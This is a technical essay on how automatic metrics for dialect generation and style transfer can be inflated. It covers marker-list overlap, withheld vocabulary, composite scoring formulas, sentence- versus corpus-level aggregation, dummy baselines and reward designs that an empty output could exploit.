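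### Withholding a fifth of the markers

The disjointness test shows that the two lists overlap completely, but not how much the overlap raises the scores. To measure that, Han divided the markers before generating any sentences. The rules could use 80 per cent of them, and the other 20 per cent were used only for scoring. Han balanced the split by region and frequency, so the withheld markers were not just the rare ones.

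Keeping the withheld markers out of the training data took several attempts. A public dictionary in the pipeline bypassed the split. The rules for one region could also still use 240 word forms and seven endings withheld in another, and the scorer counted them wherever they appeared. Han banned the withheld word forms in every region, then removed any training example in which the rules had still introduced a withheld marker. One Chungcheong ending remained available.

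Han compared two models with 8,600 synthetic examples each, matched for task, region, type of source text and training method. The marker scores in this table count only the withheld 20 per cent:

| Recovery | Rules with all markers | Rules without the withheld markers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Region identification | 71.3% | 73.3% |
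| Writing: chrF against human dialect | 67.9% | 70.2% |

Both marker scores fell sharply, while the three measures that do not use the word list rose slightly. These rises are too small to interpret, because two models trained with the full rules and differing only in random seed were 6.2, 2.0 and 4.9 points apart on the same three measures.

The withheld markers can still distinguish a good model from a poor one, since real-data training raised dialectness on them from 0.0092 to 0.0387. The model trained without these markers recovered only 8.1 per cent of that gain, scoring about 0.0116, so it had barely learned to produce them. Some leakage remained because the scorer also counts words by their ending alone, which occurred in 2.78 per cent of the training targets. This leakage should raise the score, which makes the collapse more convincing.

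The 8.1 per cent recovery understates the model's command of dialect, however, because the withheld test measures vocabulary that the rules never supplied, and nobody can work out an unfamiliar regional word from a list of other regional words. The model still used many of the forms it had been taught. On the full marker list, its dialectness recovery was about 43 per cent by Han's raw scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the model with all the markers.

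The size of the drop also depends on the training sample. A model trained on a separately drawn set of 8,758 examples scored 8.4 per cent for dialectness, close to the earlier 8.1 per cent. But a model trained on 8,590 examples from a larger pool, also made without the withheld markers, scored 28.1 per cent, and two models trained on all of that pool scored 14.3 and 16.9 per cent. The drop is large in every case, but the results vary too much to put much weight on the exact figure of 8.1 per cent.

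The two models in the main comparison were each trained once and shared only 66.2 per cent of their source sentences, so differences in the rest could have affected the results. Han therefore calls this direct evidence from an intervention, not a fully isolated estimate of cause and effect. The comparison was repeated with a second sample, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of which sentences were chosen. All the results come from one language model, though, and another might already know more Korean dialect.

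### Metric-construction coverage

A scoring list may also overlap partly with the rules. Han measures this with metric-construction coverage (MCC), the share of scoring markers that the rules can produce:

MCC = number of markers on both lists / number of markers on the scoring list

Suppose a pirate scorer uses the six markers "arr", "matey", "ye", "scurvy", "treasure" and "sails", and the rules can produce the first three. Coverage is 3/6, or 0.5. A weighted version weights each marker by its frequency in the benchmark. If the first three markers occur five times each and the others once each, the weighted coverage is 15/18, or about 0.83. The weighted value is higher whenever the rules cover the more common markers.

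Han's original scoring list has a coverage of 1 in every region. To vary the coverage, Han combined forms that the rules could produce with forms from the test sentences that they could not. Each new list had 1,168 forms per region, and there were 200 lists at each of five levels of coverage. Han then rescored outputs that the models had already written, so that only the scoring list changed. The table gives medians for dialectness, with the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the lists:

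| Coverage | Real-data score minus base score | Synthetic recovery | Range across lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0146 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.0213 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.0281 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.0356 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
| 1 | 0.0448 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

Depending on the word lists used, the same sentences appear worse than the base model's or nearly as good as the real-data model's. The 84.8 per cent at full coverage is lower than the earlier 92.3 per cent partly because the new lists are smaller and count only exact matches, not matching endings.

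Recovery becomes unstable at low coverage because its denominator, the real-data model's advantage over the base model, shrinks from 0.0448 at full coverage to 0.0146 at zero. A change of 0.005 in the synthetic model's score therefore moves its recovery by about 11 percentage points at full coverage and about 34 at zero. The denominator also varies from list to list, so recovery spans a range of about 201 points at zero coverage, compared with 23 at full coverage. The real-data model still beats the base model at every coverage level, so the scores remain informative at low coverage even where recovery summarises them poorly.

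Neither end of the sweep is a fair test, because full coverage ignores every dialect form missing from the rules and zero coverage counts only those forms. The fresh test sentences suggest a more natural level of about 49 to 67 per cent, the share of their dialect forms that the rules could produce. At that level, the sweep shows a recovery of roughly a third to a half. This inference is rough because neighbouring levels have overlapping ranges, but the recovery is well below 92.3 per cent.

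### Reused words and copied sentences

All of this can happen without the model copying a sentence. If the pirate rules changed "the weather is fine" to "the weather be fine", a model could learn the change and turn "the meeting is on Friday" into "the meeting be on Friday". The two dialect sentences share only "the" and the dialect verb "be". The second is a proper rewrite that keeps the meeting and the day.

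Han compared every synthetic training sentence of at least six words with 11.8 million real source sentences and found no exact match. The same check matched all 8,600 real-data examples, which shows that it works. However, it covered only the training data, so it does not rule out copying by the trained model. The outputs are better evidence against copying, because they kept the content of the test sentences. The main synthetic model had a meaning score of 79.46, compared with 75.78 for the real-data model, and a memorised sentence on another subject would normally score badly.

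The model repeats single words and endings that any speaker of the dialect also uses, so this is not memorised repetition, and a search for long copied passages would find nothing wrong. A high count shows only that the model has learned the forms in the rules, so it is a mistake to infer from it how much of the rest of the dialect the model has learned.

### Weaknesses of the independent measures

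Synthetic training beat real data on the meaning score because the score rises when a model changes less of its input. The real-data model edited 56 per cent as many characters as human dialect writers did, and the main synthetic model edited 45 per cent as many. Han therefore uses the meaning score only to detect degenerate outputs and leaves it out of the recovery figures.

This also affects the withholding experiment. The model trained without the withheld markers had a meaning score of 87.43, compared with 80.94 for its counterpart, so it probably changed its inputs less. That may be partly why its chrF against human dialect held up, since a dialect sentence usually shares most of its characters with the standard one. Comprehension and region identification avoid this problem, but they don't measure writing.

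*Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* shows that a reference score can be much higher for output that barely changes the input than for output that attempts the dialect. For one Jeju sentence, a near-copy of the standard Korean scored 67.82 on chrF++, which adds word sequences to chrF. An output with several dialect endings, though not Jeju ones, scored 36.80. Across the test set, Llama 3.1 scored 68.97 without examples in its prompt, but a dialect classifier assigned only 3 per cent of its outputs to the requested dialect. Gemini 1.5 scored 39.50, with 93 per cent assigned to the right dialect.

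Comparison with a single reference also penalises legitimate variation, because dialects often lack a standard spelling and two speakers may choose different words. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) reports that existing metrics handled such variation poorly in two Swiss German dialects. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes a system for translation into Arabic dialects, notes that a higher score might reflect more authentic dialect or merely closer agreement with one translator's wording. So although the 72.4 per cent recovery depends less on the marker list than the 92.3 per cent recovery does, it doesn't measure dialect quality alone.

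Han collected no human ratings, which could have helped to settle the matter, but *DiaLLM* reports some for a similar setup in English. The rules that produced its training data, the reward used in further training and the feature-density score all draw on the same catalogue of dialect features. GRPO, the training method that optimised the reward most aggressively, achieved the highest density in all three model families tested. Human judges compared its outputs with those of a model trained only on the rule-made examples. Excluding ties, they found the GRPO output more dialectal in 46 per cent of comparisons for Australian English, 55 per cent for Indian English and 38 per cent for Northern British English.

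The extra density thus brought no consistent gain that people could notice. The test was small, with two judges per variety and one model family, and agreement between the Australian judges was close to chance. The researchers treat density only as a check on training, because the score and the reward use the same catalogue.

### Shared classifiers and judges

A scorer can depend on the training or generation process even where no word list is involved. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* describes a system that checks each output with a dialect classifier and tries again if the classifier predicts the wrong dialect. One version also generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest classifier score. The reported success rate comes from the same classifier. With examples in the prompt, this procedure raised the average success rate from 33 to 62 per cent, while BLEU fell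 from 54.25 to 45.41. Outputs selected using the classifier were likely to pass when it scored them again, and outputs that moved away from standard Korean were likely to get lower BLEU scores, so neither number shows how much the dialect improved.

A related problem can arise when a language model judges a model trained on its own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models on answers from larger ones, then having the larger models judge the small models' work. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the judges, the win rate each gave the Mistral model trained on its own answers was on average 23.6 per cent above the mean of the two judges' rates. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the figure was −0.1 per cent. A shared origin therefore does not guarantee inflation, and the bias has to be measured for each pair. In character dialogue, the rewriting system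 and the style scorer may likewise learn from the same lines.

### Withholding as a general remedy

Researchers who study relations between words have long kept test vocabulary out of the training data. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) studies programs that detect whether one word names a category containing another, as "animal" does for "cat". A program can succeed by memorising that "animal" is usually a category, without comparing the two words. A lexical split prevents this by giving the training and test sets entirely different vocabularies. It also shrinks the dataset, because every pair with one word from each vocabulary must be discarded.

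Withholding exact word forms may not be enough in a language with many endings, as the leakage through Korean suffixes showed. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) divides words by lemma, or dictionary form, so "leg" and "legs" always stay in the same group. A Korean scorer would need a comparable rule for endings, although withholding every common ending might leave little grammar in the synthetic text for a model to learn.

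The same principle applies to rules as well as vocabulary. *Compositional Benchmark Synthesis for Hierarchical Human Action Recognition* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) assembles recorded human actions into longer artificial episodes and uses 25 logical rules for evaluation. The program that builds the episodes enforces only three of those rules, so a model cannot satisfy the other 22 merely by reconstructing the program.

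For Korean, Han proposes a scoring list from outside the corpora, such as a published dialect dictionary. The dictionary's coverage would still need checking, since it may well contain the same famous words as the rules. In the sweep, lists that shared no words with the rules separated the real-data model from the base model by only about a third as much as lists with full overlap. A useful dictionary would therefore need enough common dialect words that the rules lack.

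## Combining style, meaning and fluency in one number

Even a style scorer that shares nothing with the training data would score Output 2 highly, so researchers who want to rank systems have to weigh style against meaning and fluency. They can use a composite metric, one number computed from two or more component scores. The formula determines how much lost meaning a high style score can make up for. The result also depends on whether researchers combine the scores for each sentence or average them over the test set first.

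### Six formulas for two scores

Let S be the style score of one output and M its meaning score, both between 0 and 1. Six common ways to combine them are:

- arithmetic mean: (S + M) / 2
- geometric mean: √(S × M)
- harmonic mean: 2 × S × M / (S + M)
- product: S × M
- hard gate: S if M is at least 0.75, otherwise 0
- subtractive penalty: S − λ × (1 − M), where λ is a weight that the evaluator chooses

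Suppose a good output scores 0.80 on both style and meaning. An output with perfect style gets the same combined score with a meaning score of only 0.60 under the arithmetic mean, 0.64 under the geometric mean or product, and 0.67 under the harmonic mean. It needs 0.75 under the gate. Under the subtractive penalty, it needs 0.60 if λ is 1 and 0.40 if λ is 0.5.

Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in style cancels a loss of 0.1 in meaning no matter how little meaning is left, so an output with perfect style and no meaning still scores 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in training rewards that add up the items on a checklist, where a response that misses a critical item can make up for the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. The subtractive penalty also has this weakness. With λ = 1, it equals S + M − 1, which ranks outputs in the same order as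 the arithmetic mean.

When the style and meaning scores are multiplied, doubling the style score offsets halving the meaning score, but no style score can make up for a meaning score of zero. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks individual outputs in the same order. The two can rank systems differently, though, when scores are averaged over several outputs. Suppose one system scores 0.5 for both style and meaning on every output, while another scores 0.9 for both on one output and zero for both on a second. The first system has an average geometric mean of 0.5 and an average product of 0.25, and the second has 0.45 and 0.405, so the product ranks the second system higher even though the geometric mean ranks it lower. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance between the scores more than the geometric mean does, and it never exceeds twice the lower score.

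Under the hard gate, high style and fluency scores can't make up for a meaning score below the threshold, and differences in meaning above the threshold have no effect. Meaning scores of 0.76 and 1.00 get the same credit, while 0.74 gets none. A more elaborate gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but aren't fully satisfied.

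Multiplying by a score that can only be 0 or 1 acts as a gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that multiplying by a continuous score acts as a softer gate. In its experiments on shortening language models' answers, versions with a hard gate did worse than multiplication and produced answers that were too short. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) softens the product further by multiplying the reward by factors of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of faulty steps and λ is below 1, so no single fault can reduce the reward to zero.

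*FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, shows how much the method of combining scores can matter. Some candidate replies were strong on what the paper calls cognitive signals but weak on strategy or outcome. Their average reward was 103.4 per cent of the overall mean when the scores were added, and 27.6 per cent when strategy and outcome acted as multiplicative gates. A large drop was almost inevitable, because the gates use the scores on which these replies were weak.

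### The pirate outputs

The table applies the six formulas to the four pirate outputs, with assumed style and meaning scores. The gate is at 0.75 and λ is 1.

| Output | Style | Meaning | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Product | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful rewrite | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.585 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2. Recited line | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.436 | 0.330 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.15 |
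| 3. Stacked keywords | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.630 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4. Copied input with a catchphrase | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.704 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

All six formulas rank the recited line last, although the gate ties it with the stacked keywords (Output 3). Only the gate ranks the faithful rewrite above the stacked keywords, and this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the stacked keywords would pass and rank first with a score of 0.90.

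Output 4 comes first in every column. It beats the faithful rewrite by 0.15 on style and loses by 0.02 on meaning, so a weighted average would need to put more than 88 per cent of its weight on meaning to reverse the order. At 90 per cent, Output 1 would score 0.875 and Output 4 0.872, but an unchanged copy of the input, with perfect meaning and a style score of 0.05, would score 0.905. A gate at 0.89 would exclude Output 4, but no automatic meaning score is precise enough to justify a decision based on a difference of 0.02. The component scores are at fault, because the added cry raises the style score, the copied message raises the meaning score, and neither score measures whether the system rewrote the message.

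Adding a fluency score would not help, because Output 4 is grammatical. It could also lower the faithful rewrite's score, since "the meeting be moved" is an error in standard English. Krishna and colleagues scored fluency with a classifier trained on judgements of grammatical acceptability. In their collection of 11 styles, the classifier accepted only 59.9 per cent of the original Shakespeare lines, 56.4 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 40.2 per cent of the Romantic poetry. If a composite multiplies by 0 whenever the classifier rejects a sentence, much authentic text in these styles scores zero.

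### Averaging before or after combining

Corpus-level aggregation averages each component over the test set and then combines the averages, while sentence-level aggregation combines the components for each output and then averages the results.

Suppose a test set has two sentences. For one, the system recites a line from the corpus and gets 1 for style and 0 for meaning. For the other, it copies the input and gets 0 for style and 1 for meaning. Both averages are 0.5, so the corpus-level geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. The sentence-level product is 0 for both outputs, so the overall score is also 0, which is correct because the system never did the task.

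This comparison changes both the formula and the order of calculation, but the order determines whether the score is 0. A corpus-level product would still be 0.25, while a sentence-level geometric mean would be 0. The arithmetic mean gives the system 0.5 in either order.

For the product, a standard identity shows what the corpus-level calculation leaves out:

average of (S × M) = average S × average M + covariance of S and M

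Covariance is positive if style and meaning tend to be high in the same outputs, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. In the example it is −0.25, which exactly cancels the corpus-level product. A system that alternates between reciting and copying has a strongly negative covariance, which the corpus-level product does not include.

### The dummy system of Krishna and colleagues

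In 2020, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers and found that only five combined their metrics. Three of those five combined the metrics for each sentence and reported an absolute score, all using a method designed for human ratings. Some other papers asked people which of two outputs was better overall. Krishna and colleagues note that such comparisons give no absolute score for later work to refer to, and that a person's single overall rating tends to be more biased than a combination of separate ratings.

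They then tested the metric with a dummy system, a program that never rewrites a sentence. With probability p it copies the input, and otherwise it returns a random sentence from the target-style corpus. They tuned p on validation data, which gave 0.4 for converting between formal and informal English and 0.5 for modern and Shakespearean English.

They compared their own system, STRAP, with two published systems: UNMT (2019), which adapts a method from machine translation, and DLSM (2020). STRAP first paraphrases the input to remove its style, then uses a second model to rewrite the paraphrase in the target style.

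To score the systems at sentence level, they proposed a metric called J:

J = average over all test sentences of (style × meaning × fluency)

Style and fluency are yes-or-no verdicts from classifiers, and meaning is a graded similarity score. J is therefore the average meaning score after every output that fails on style or fluency has been set to zero. The table compares it with the corpus-level geometric mean of the same three components, on a scale of 0 to 100:

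| System | Formality, geometric mean | Formality, J | Shakespeare, geometric mean | Shakespeare, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 33.3 | 4.2 | 37.1 | 7.2 |
| Dummy system | 58.9 | 7.3 | 51.6 | 4.1 |
| UNMT | 58.7 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 14.6 |
| DLSM | 58.5 | 18.6 | 53.5 | 16.3 |
| STRAP | 76.3 | 45.5 | 70.1 | 34.7 |
| Human reference | 94.2 | 83.8 | 89.4 | 70.5 |

On formality, the dummy narrowly beats both published systems at corpus level. On Shakespeare, it beats UNMT but not DLSM. The leads are small, but a program that does no rewriting should not come close to either system. Under J, it scores far below both systems on both tasks.

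Multiplying the published averages shows that the order of calculation causes the change. On formality, the product of the corpus averages is 20.4 for the dummy, 20.2 for UNMT and 20.0 for DLSM. When the scores are combined for each sentence before averaging, the dummy falls to 7.3, while UNMT scores 20.0 and DLSM 18.6. The dummy falls so far because its style and meaning scores came from separate sets of outputs, which was not true of the two published systems, although their averages were poor.

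The result also holds when BLEU is the meaning score. The dummy's corpus-level lead on formality grew, with a score of 44.4 against 39.7 for UNMT and 42.6 for DLSM. At sentence level, its score fell to 2.4, against 11.7 for UNMT and 9.5 for DLSM.

The dummy's J is low but not zero, at 7.3 on formality and 4.1 on Shakespeare. On formality, most of the score comes from random sentences. The published figures imply that these sentences got a meaning score of about 11 out of 100, although they had nothing to do with the input. On Shakespeare, most of the score comes from copied inputs that the classifier already labelled as the target style.

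Even small remaining scores like these can beat weak systems. In a second comparison, on another part of the formality data, Krishna and colleagues scored the outputs of ten earlier systems. The dummy got a J of 8.5 and beat eight of them, including the retrieval baseline that returns stored sentences, which scored 90.0 for style and 5.5 on J. The dummy benefited from the fluency score because people wrote all its sentences. The classifier accepted 91.5 per cent of them, compared with between 8.0 and 62.1 per cent for the eight systems it beat. Without fluency in the product, the dummy beat only two of the ten. A sentence-level product can therefore rank a program that does nothing above systems that attempt the task but often produce broken sentences.

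Human ratings agree with J when the difference between systems is large. Crowdworkers judged 150 outputs from each system, and the researchers counted those that were grammatical paraphrases and passed the style classifier. On formality, 41.3 per cent of STRAP's outputs qualified, compared with 10.0 per cent of DLSM's and 7.3 per cent of UNMT's. UNMT had scored slightly higher than DLSM on the automatic J. The human ratings reversed that order, but the difference is about 15 outputs against 11 and could easily be chance.

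Unlike the six formulas above, J ranks the faithful rewrite first if all four pirate outputs pass the style and fluency classifiers. J then equals the meaning score, which is 0.90 for the faithful rewrite and 0.88 for Output 4. This lead is fragile because J doesn't increase with style beyond what the classifier requires, so a copied message followed by a single "Arr!" could pass with a higher meaning score than either output. A classifier that relies on obvious markers would also fail the faithful rewrite, giving it a J of zero.

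### Sentence-level products as a standard

The sentence-level product has since become an official ranking method. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes how the 2025 CLEF competition on removing abusive language ranked its entries, by averaging the product of style, meaning and fluency over all samples. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives a more detailed formula for the meaning score:

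meaning = 0.4 × similarity to the input + 0.6 × similarity to a human rewrite

An unchanged copy gets full marks only on the first part of the meaning score. If the human rewrite has a similarity of 0.8 to the input, the copy's meaning score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.88. The deduction is small, so the ranking relies mainly on the style score to reject copies. That works well for detoxification, because a copied abusive sentence is still abusive. It would work less well for Output 4, which adds a pirate's cry to the copied message.

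Mukherjee and colleagues still used the geometric mean in 2025 to combine style, content and fluency into an overall score. They also tested weighted geometric means of several metrics for one property. They tuned some of the weights on the same human ratings they used to evaluate the result, and describe these combinations as "oracle" metrics that show potential but are not ready for use.

### A product of averages in 2025

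Multiplying the components does not guarantee sentence-level aggregation. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, present StyliTruth, a method that alters a language model's internal activations so that it answers questions in a given style without becoming less truthful. The styles are Shakespeare's English and that of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Their overall style score is:

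overall assessment = style intensity × semantic preservation × fluency

Style intensity is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target style. Semantic preservation is the average similarity between the model's original answers and the stylised ones. Fluency is the average of 1 / (1 + log perplexity). For StyliTruth in the Chinese style, these scores are 0.9125, 0.6599 and 0.2574. Their product is 0.1550, which matches the published overall score exactly, as do the products for all six methods in both styles. Because the metric multiplies scores for the whole test set, it has the weakness that the dummy system exposed five years earlier.

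Suppose a dummy system returns the original answer half the time, with style 0 and meaning 1, and a memorised line the other half, with style 1 and meaning 0.4. Its fluency is always 0.30. Multiplying its average scores gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.105, about the same as the 0.1047 that DRESS, an existing method, scored in the Chinese style. Multiplying the three scores for each answer and then averaging the products would give only 0.06.

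However, this probably has little effect on the published ranking. StyliTruth's answers passed the style classifier 91.25 per cent of the time, so few of them can have kept the meaning at the expense of style. However the style and meaning scores are paired across individual answers, the sentence-level product of the two must be between about 0.57 and 0.66, and the corpus-level figure is 0.60.

The product also lets a higher fluency score make up for a lower meaning score. In the Chinese style, a method called Vector Prompt scored 0.4606 for preserving meaning, well below StyliTruth's 0.6599. But it scored about 31 per cent higher on fluency and 8 per cent higher on style, so its overall score was almost the same, 0.1528 against 0.1550.

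Shen and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of the overall style score and the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. In the Chinese style, a method called LM Steer had the highest share of such answers, 0.5972, but it barely changed the style and had an overall style score of 0.0142. Its final score was 0.0277, the lowest of the six methods. An arithmetic mean would have given it 0.31, the second-highest score.

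### Surprise as a bonus for meeting a constraint

Some composites treat their components unequally. Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, test how creatively language models fill blanks in a story. Each group of blanks has written constraints. For example, the narrator must have a brain abnormality that causes pain and a job related to it. The score for a group is:

score = satisfaction × (1 + λ × surprise)

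Three judge models rate satisfaction, which is how well the text meets the constraints. Surprise is the distance, in embedding space, between a model's wording and the average of all the models tested. With λ at 1, an answer that meets every constraint earns 1 if it is unsurprising and up to 2 if it is highly surprising. An answer that meets none earns 0, however surprising it is.

Twelve models each filled in the same Chinese mystery story, which had 36 blanks in seven groups. The maximum total score was 14. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, had the second-highest surprise score, 0.720, but the lowest satisfaction score, 0.538. Its total of 6.44 was the lowest, while the others scored between 7.46 and 8.69. Zou and Xu suggest that its surprise score partly reflects its age, because its wording differs from that of newer models. The ranking is not strong evidence for the formula, because a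 simple average of the two scores would also have put GPT-3.5-turbo last. The judges also agreed poorly, with a coefficient of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In practice, surprise can count even where a constraint is not met, because satisfaction is a graded score and Zou and Xu average satisfaction and surprise within each group before combining them. Suppose that half of a group meets its constraints in a dull way and the other half is surprising but fails them. Satisfaction and surprise both average 0.5, so the group scores 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75. Scored separately, the halves would get 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. This is the corpus-level problem on a small scale. Zou and Xu group the blanks because the answers must fit together and many constraints apply only to the whole group. Their rating scale also limits the effect by capping the score at 1 out of 5 when the text violates a mandatory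 condition.

The asymmetric formula would need changes before it could score style transfer. With meaning in place of satisfaction and style in place of surprise, the four pirate outputs score 1.49, 0.39, 1.33 and 1.58. The faithful rewrite now scores higher than the stacked keywords, but Output 4 still ranks first. An unchanged copy of the input, with a style score of 0.05, gets 1.05 out of 2 because the formula gives the base credit for meaning alone. A program can preserve meaning in style transfer just by copying the input, whereas meeting the constraints in a story takes some work.

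### Penalties that an empty output can avoid

The choice between a penalty and a gate matters most when a model trains on the score, because training pushes the model towards any output that scores well. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a training reward for a model that transcribes images of document pages. The reward has 34 terms, 12 of them penalties, and is mostly a weighted sum. But a gate multiplies seven terms that score the content, reducing their credit if the output is much too long, much too short or repetitive.

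Outputs that are too long also incur a subtractive penalty. For short outputs the researchers use only the gate, because a penalty "can give an empty output a higher reward" than half a page. For example, half a page might earn 0.3 for content and lose 0.5 for being short, giving it a reward of −0.2. An empty output would get a higher reward, 0, if the check needs some text to measure and so applies no penalty. A gate cannot produce this reversal as long as an empty output has a content score of zero, because multiplying the half page's 0.3 by any positive factor gives a reward above zero.

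The gate for short outputs depends on this ratio:

ratio = (output length + 250) / reference length

Lengths are in characters, and the added 250 keeps short pages from losing credit over a small difference in length. The factor is 1 when the ratio is at least 0.6, falls steadily to 0.3 as the ratio falls to 0.2, and stays at 0.3 below that. For a reference page of 5,000 characters, a transcription of half the page has a ratio of 0.55 and keeps about 91 per cent of its content credit. An empty transcription has a ratio of 0.05 and a factor of 0.3, but its content credit should already be zero.

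Before training, Rangapur and colleagues tested each term of their score on constructed answers, much as a dummy system is used to test a metric. Terms with nothing to compare returned a fixed middle score, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the total. An empty answer could also score well on reading order, because it had no items to be out of order. They changed the rules so that a term with nothing to compare returns zero and a check on order requires some content.

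The penalty for unfinished tables raised a similar difficulty. If it applied only to tables left open, the model would be penalised less for omitting a table than for starting one and running out of space. The final version therefore also applies when the output has far fewer rows than the table should have. In a trial run that gave all the terms comparable influence, the model removed formatting to avoid a penalty for excess formatting. The formatting score collapsed, which lowered the overall score.

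Subtracting an overlap penalty from the style score could create the same incentive. A recited pirate line with a style score of 0.95 and a penalty of 1 would get −0.05, less than a plain English sentence with a style score of 0.05 and no overlap. Multiplying the style score by a novelty factor that falls to zero for a complete copy would give the recited line 0 and the plain sentence at most 0.05.

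## The Valid Style Score in character dialogue

Zhu's study of fictional characters uses a hard gate that credits an output's style only if its meaning score exceeds 0.75, so a high style score can't make up for lost meaning. The paper has two versions, with different characters, test sentences and baselines. In each version, a system with a very high style score drops to last place once the gate applies. That system retrieves stored lines in the first version, and is GLM-4.7, a prompted large language model, in the revised version.

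### The rewriting task

Each system receives a plain Chinese sentence and must rewrite it as a named character would say it, without answering it or changing its content. Zhu chose single sentences over whole conversations so that a system's skill at managing a dialogue would not affect the result.

To make training pairs, Zhu takes lines in a character's style and has a language model rewrite each one in neutral language. The neutral sentence is the input and the original line is the target, so the right answer during training is always a line from the target-style corpus. The first version has 5,786 pairs for five characters, and the revised version has 8,272 for eight.

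The proposed system is a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Its prompt contains the character's name, top keywords by TF-PMI, personality labels such as "energetic" or "rational", and the neutral sentence. The model also receives a few statistics about the character's sentence structure. It learns to write a short explanation of how the character would change the sentence, followed by the rewrite.

The revised version adds a second training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one in each pair. Zhu generates the rejected outputs by removing the character's lexical signature from the prompt and running the model again. These outputs are faithful but bland, so training the model to avoid them pushes it towards the character's vocabulary.

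There are three baselines in the revised version:

- Retrieval: the same small model, without fine-tuning, sees lines from the training set as examples.
- Ordinary fine-tuning: the same small model trains on rewriting, with keywords in its prompt but without the explanations, the structural statistics or the preference stage.
- Prompting: GLM-4.7 receives two examples, the keywords and the personality labels.

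Both versions use 150 test inputs. In the first version, 42 are everyday remarks from a collection of Chinese online conversations. The other 108 come from lines by Raiden Shogun and Haruhi Suzumiya, two characters whose speech is full of references to their fictional worlds. Zhu neutralised these lines by hand, for example by changing "pursuing eternity" to "pursuing lasting values". The paper describes both characters as held out from training, but its table of training data lists 933 pairs for Haruhi. The revised test set is also split in two, with 96 inputs in one part and 54 in the other.

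### From the Valid Style Score to a pass rate

Zhu calls the gated metric the Valid Style Score:

Valid Style Score = average over all outputs of (style × pass)

"Pass" is 1 if the meaning score exceeds 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The meaning score is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the output and the neutral input, and the style score is the output's similarity to the character's centroid.

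The Valid Style Score combines meaning and style for each sentence, so a system cannot earn credit by being faithful in one output and stylish in another. But an unchanged copy of the input has a meaning score of 1 and always passes. Only its style score limits its credit, and that score may not be very low for a character with a restrained voice.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how many outputs passed. The Valid Style Score equals the pass rate multiplied by the average style score of the outputs that passed. If those outputs were as stylish as the rest, then:

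pass rate ≈ Valid Style Score / raw style score

The assumption may be wrong, since outputs that keep the meaning could well be less stylish than those that lose it. If so, the true pass rate is higher than the estimate. Even without the assumption, the pass rate must be at least the Valid Style Score and at most 1 minus the difference between the raw and valid scores, because no style score can exceed 1.

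### Retrieval in the first version

In the first version, the retrieval baseline had a raw style score of 0.88, a meaning score of 0.51 and a Valid Style Score of 0.10. By the estimate above, about 11 per cent of its outputs passed, with limits of 10 and 22 per cent. The best proposed model, which rewrote sentences without first writing an explanation, had a Valid Style Score of 0.569.

Zhu attributes the proposed models' lower raw style scores to their novel wording, and the high scores of retrieval and heavy prompting to their tendency to reuse existing catchphrases. The catchphrase explanation is a reasonable guess for a system that has character lines in its prompt. A retrieved line would probably be close to the centroid and far from the input, which fits the values of 0.88 and 0.51.

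A system that composes a new reply in the character's voice, instead of rewriting the input, would also score high on style and low on meaning. The revised paper includes a possible example. The input, for a playful character called MuICE, was a greeting followed by a question about whether the other person needed anything. The retrieval system kept the greeting, then asked whether the other person had had a happy day and what they would like to chat about. This reply could be a stored line or a new one, and the scores do not distinguish between the two.

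The reason for the proposed models' lower style scores is also uncertain. Zhu suggests that new wording in the character's style might score lower than repeated wording, but a sentence too close to the neutral input would also score lower. Comparing the outputs with the training lines and the inputs would distinguish these explanations. Zhu did not count overlap with the training text, so memorised repetition remains an inference from the scores.

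### Prompting in the revised version

In the revised version GLM-4.7 had the highest raw style score and the lowest valid one. The last column of this table is the estimate described above, and the other figures are Zhu's:

| System | Meaning | Style | Harmonic mean | Valid Style Score | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed model with DPO | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.759 | 0.632 | 87% |
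| Proposed model without DPO | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.719 | 0.610 | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.883 | 0.580 | 0.666 | 0.537 | 93% |
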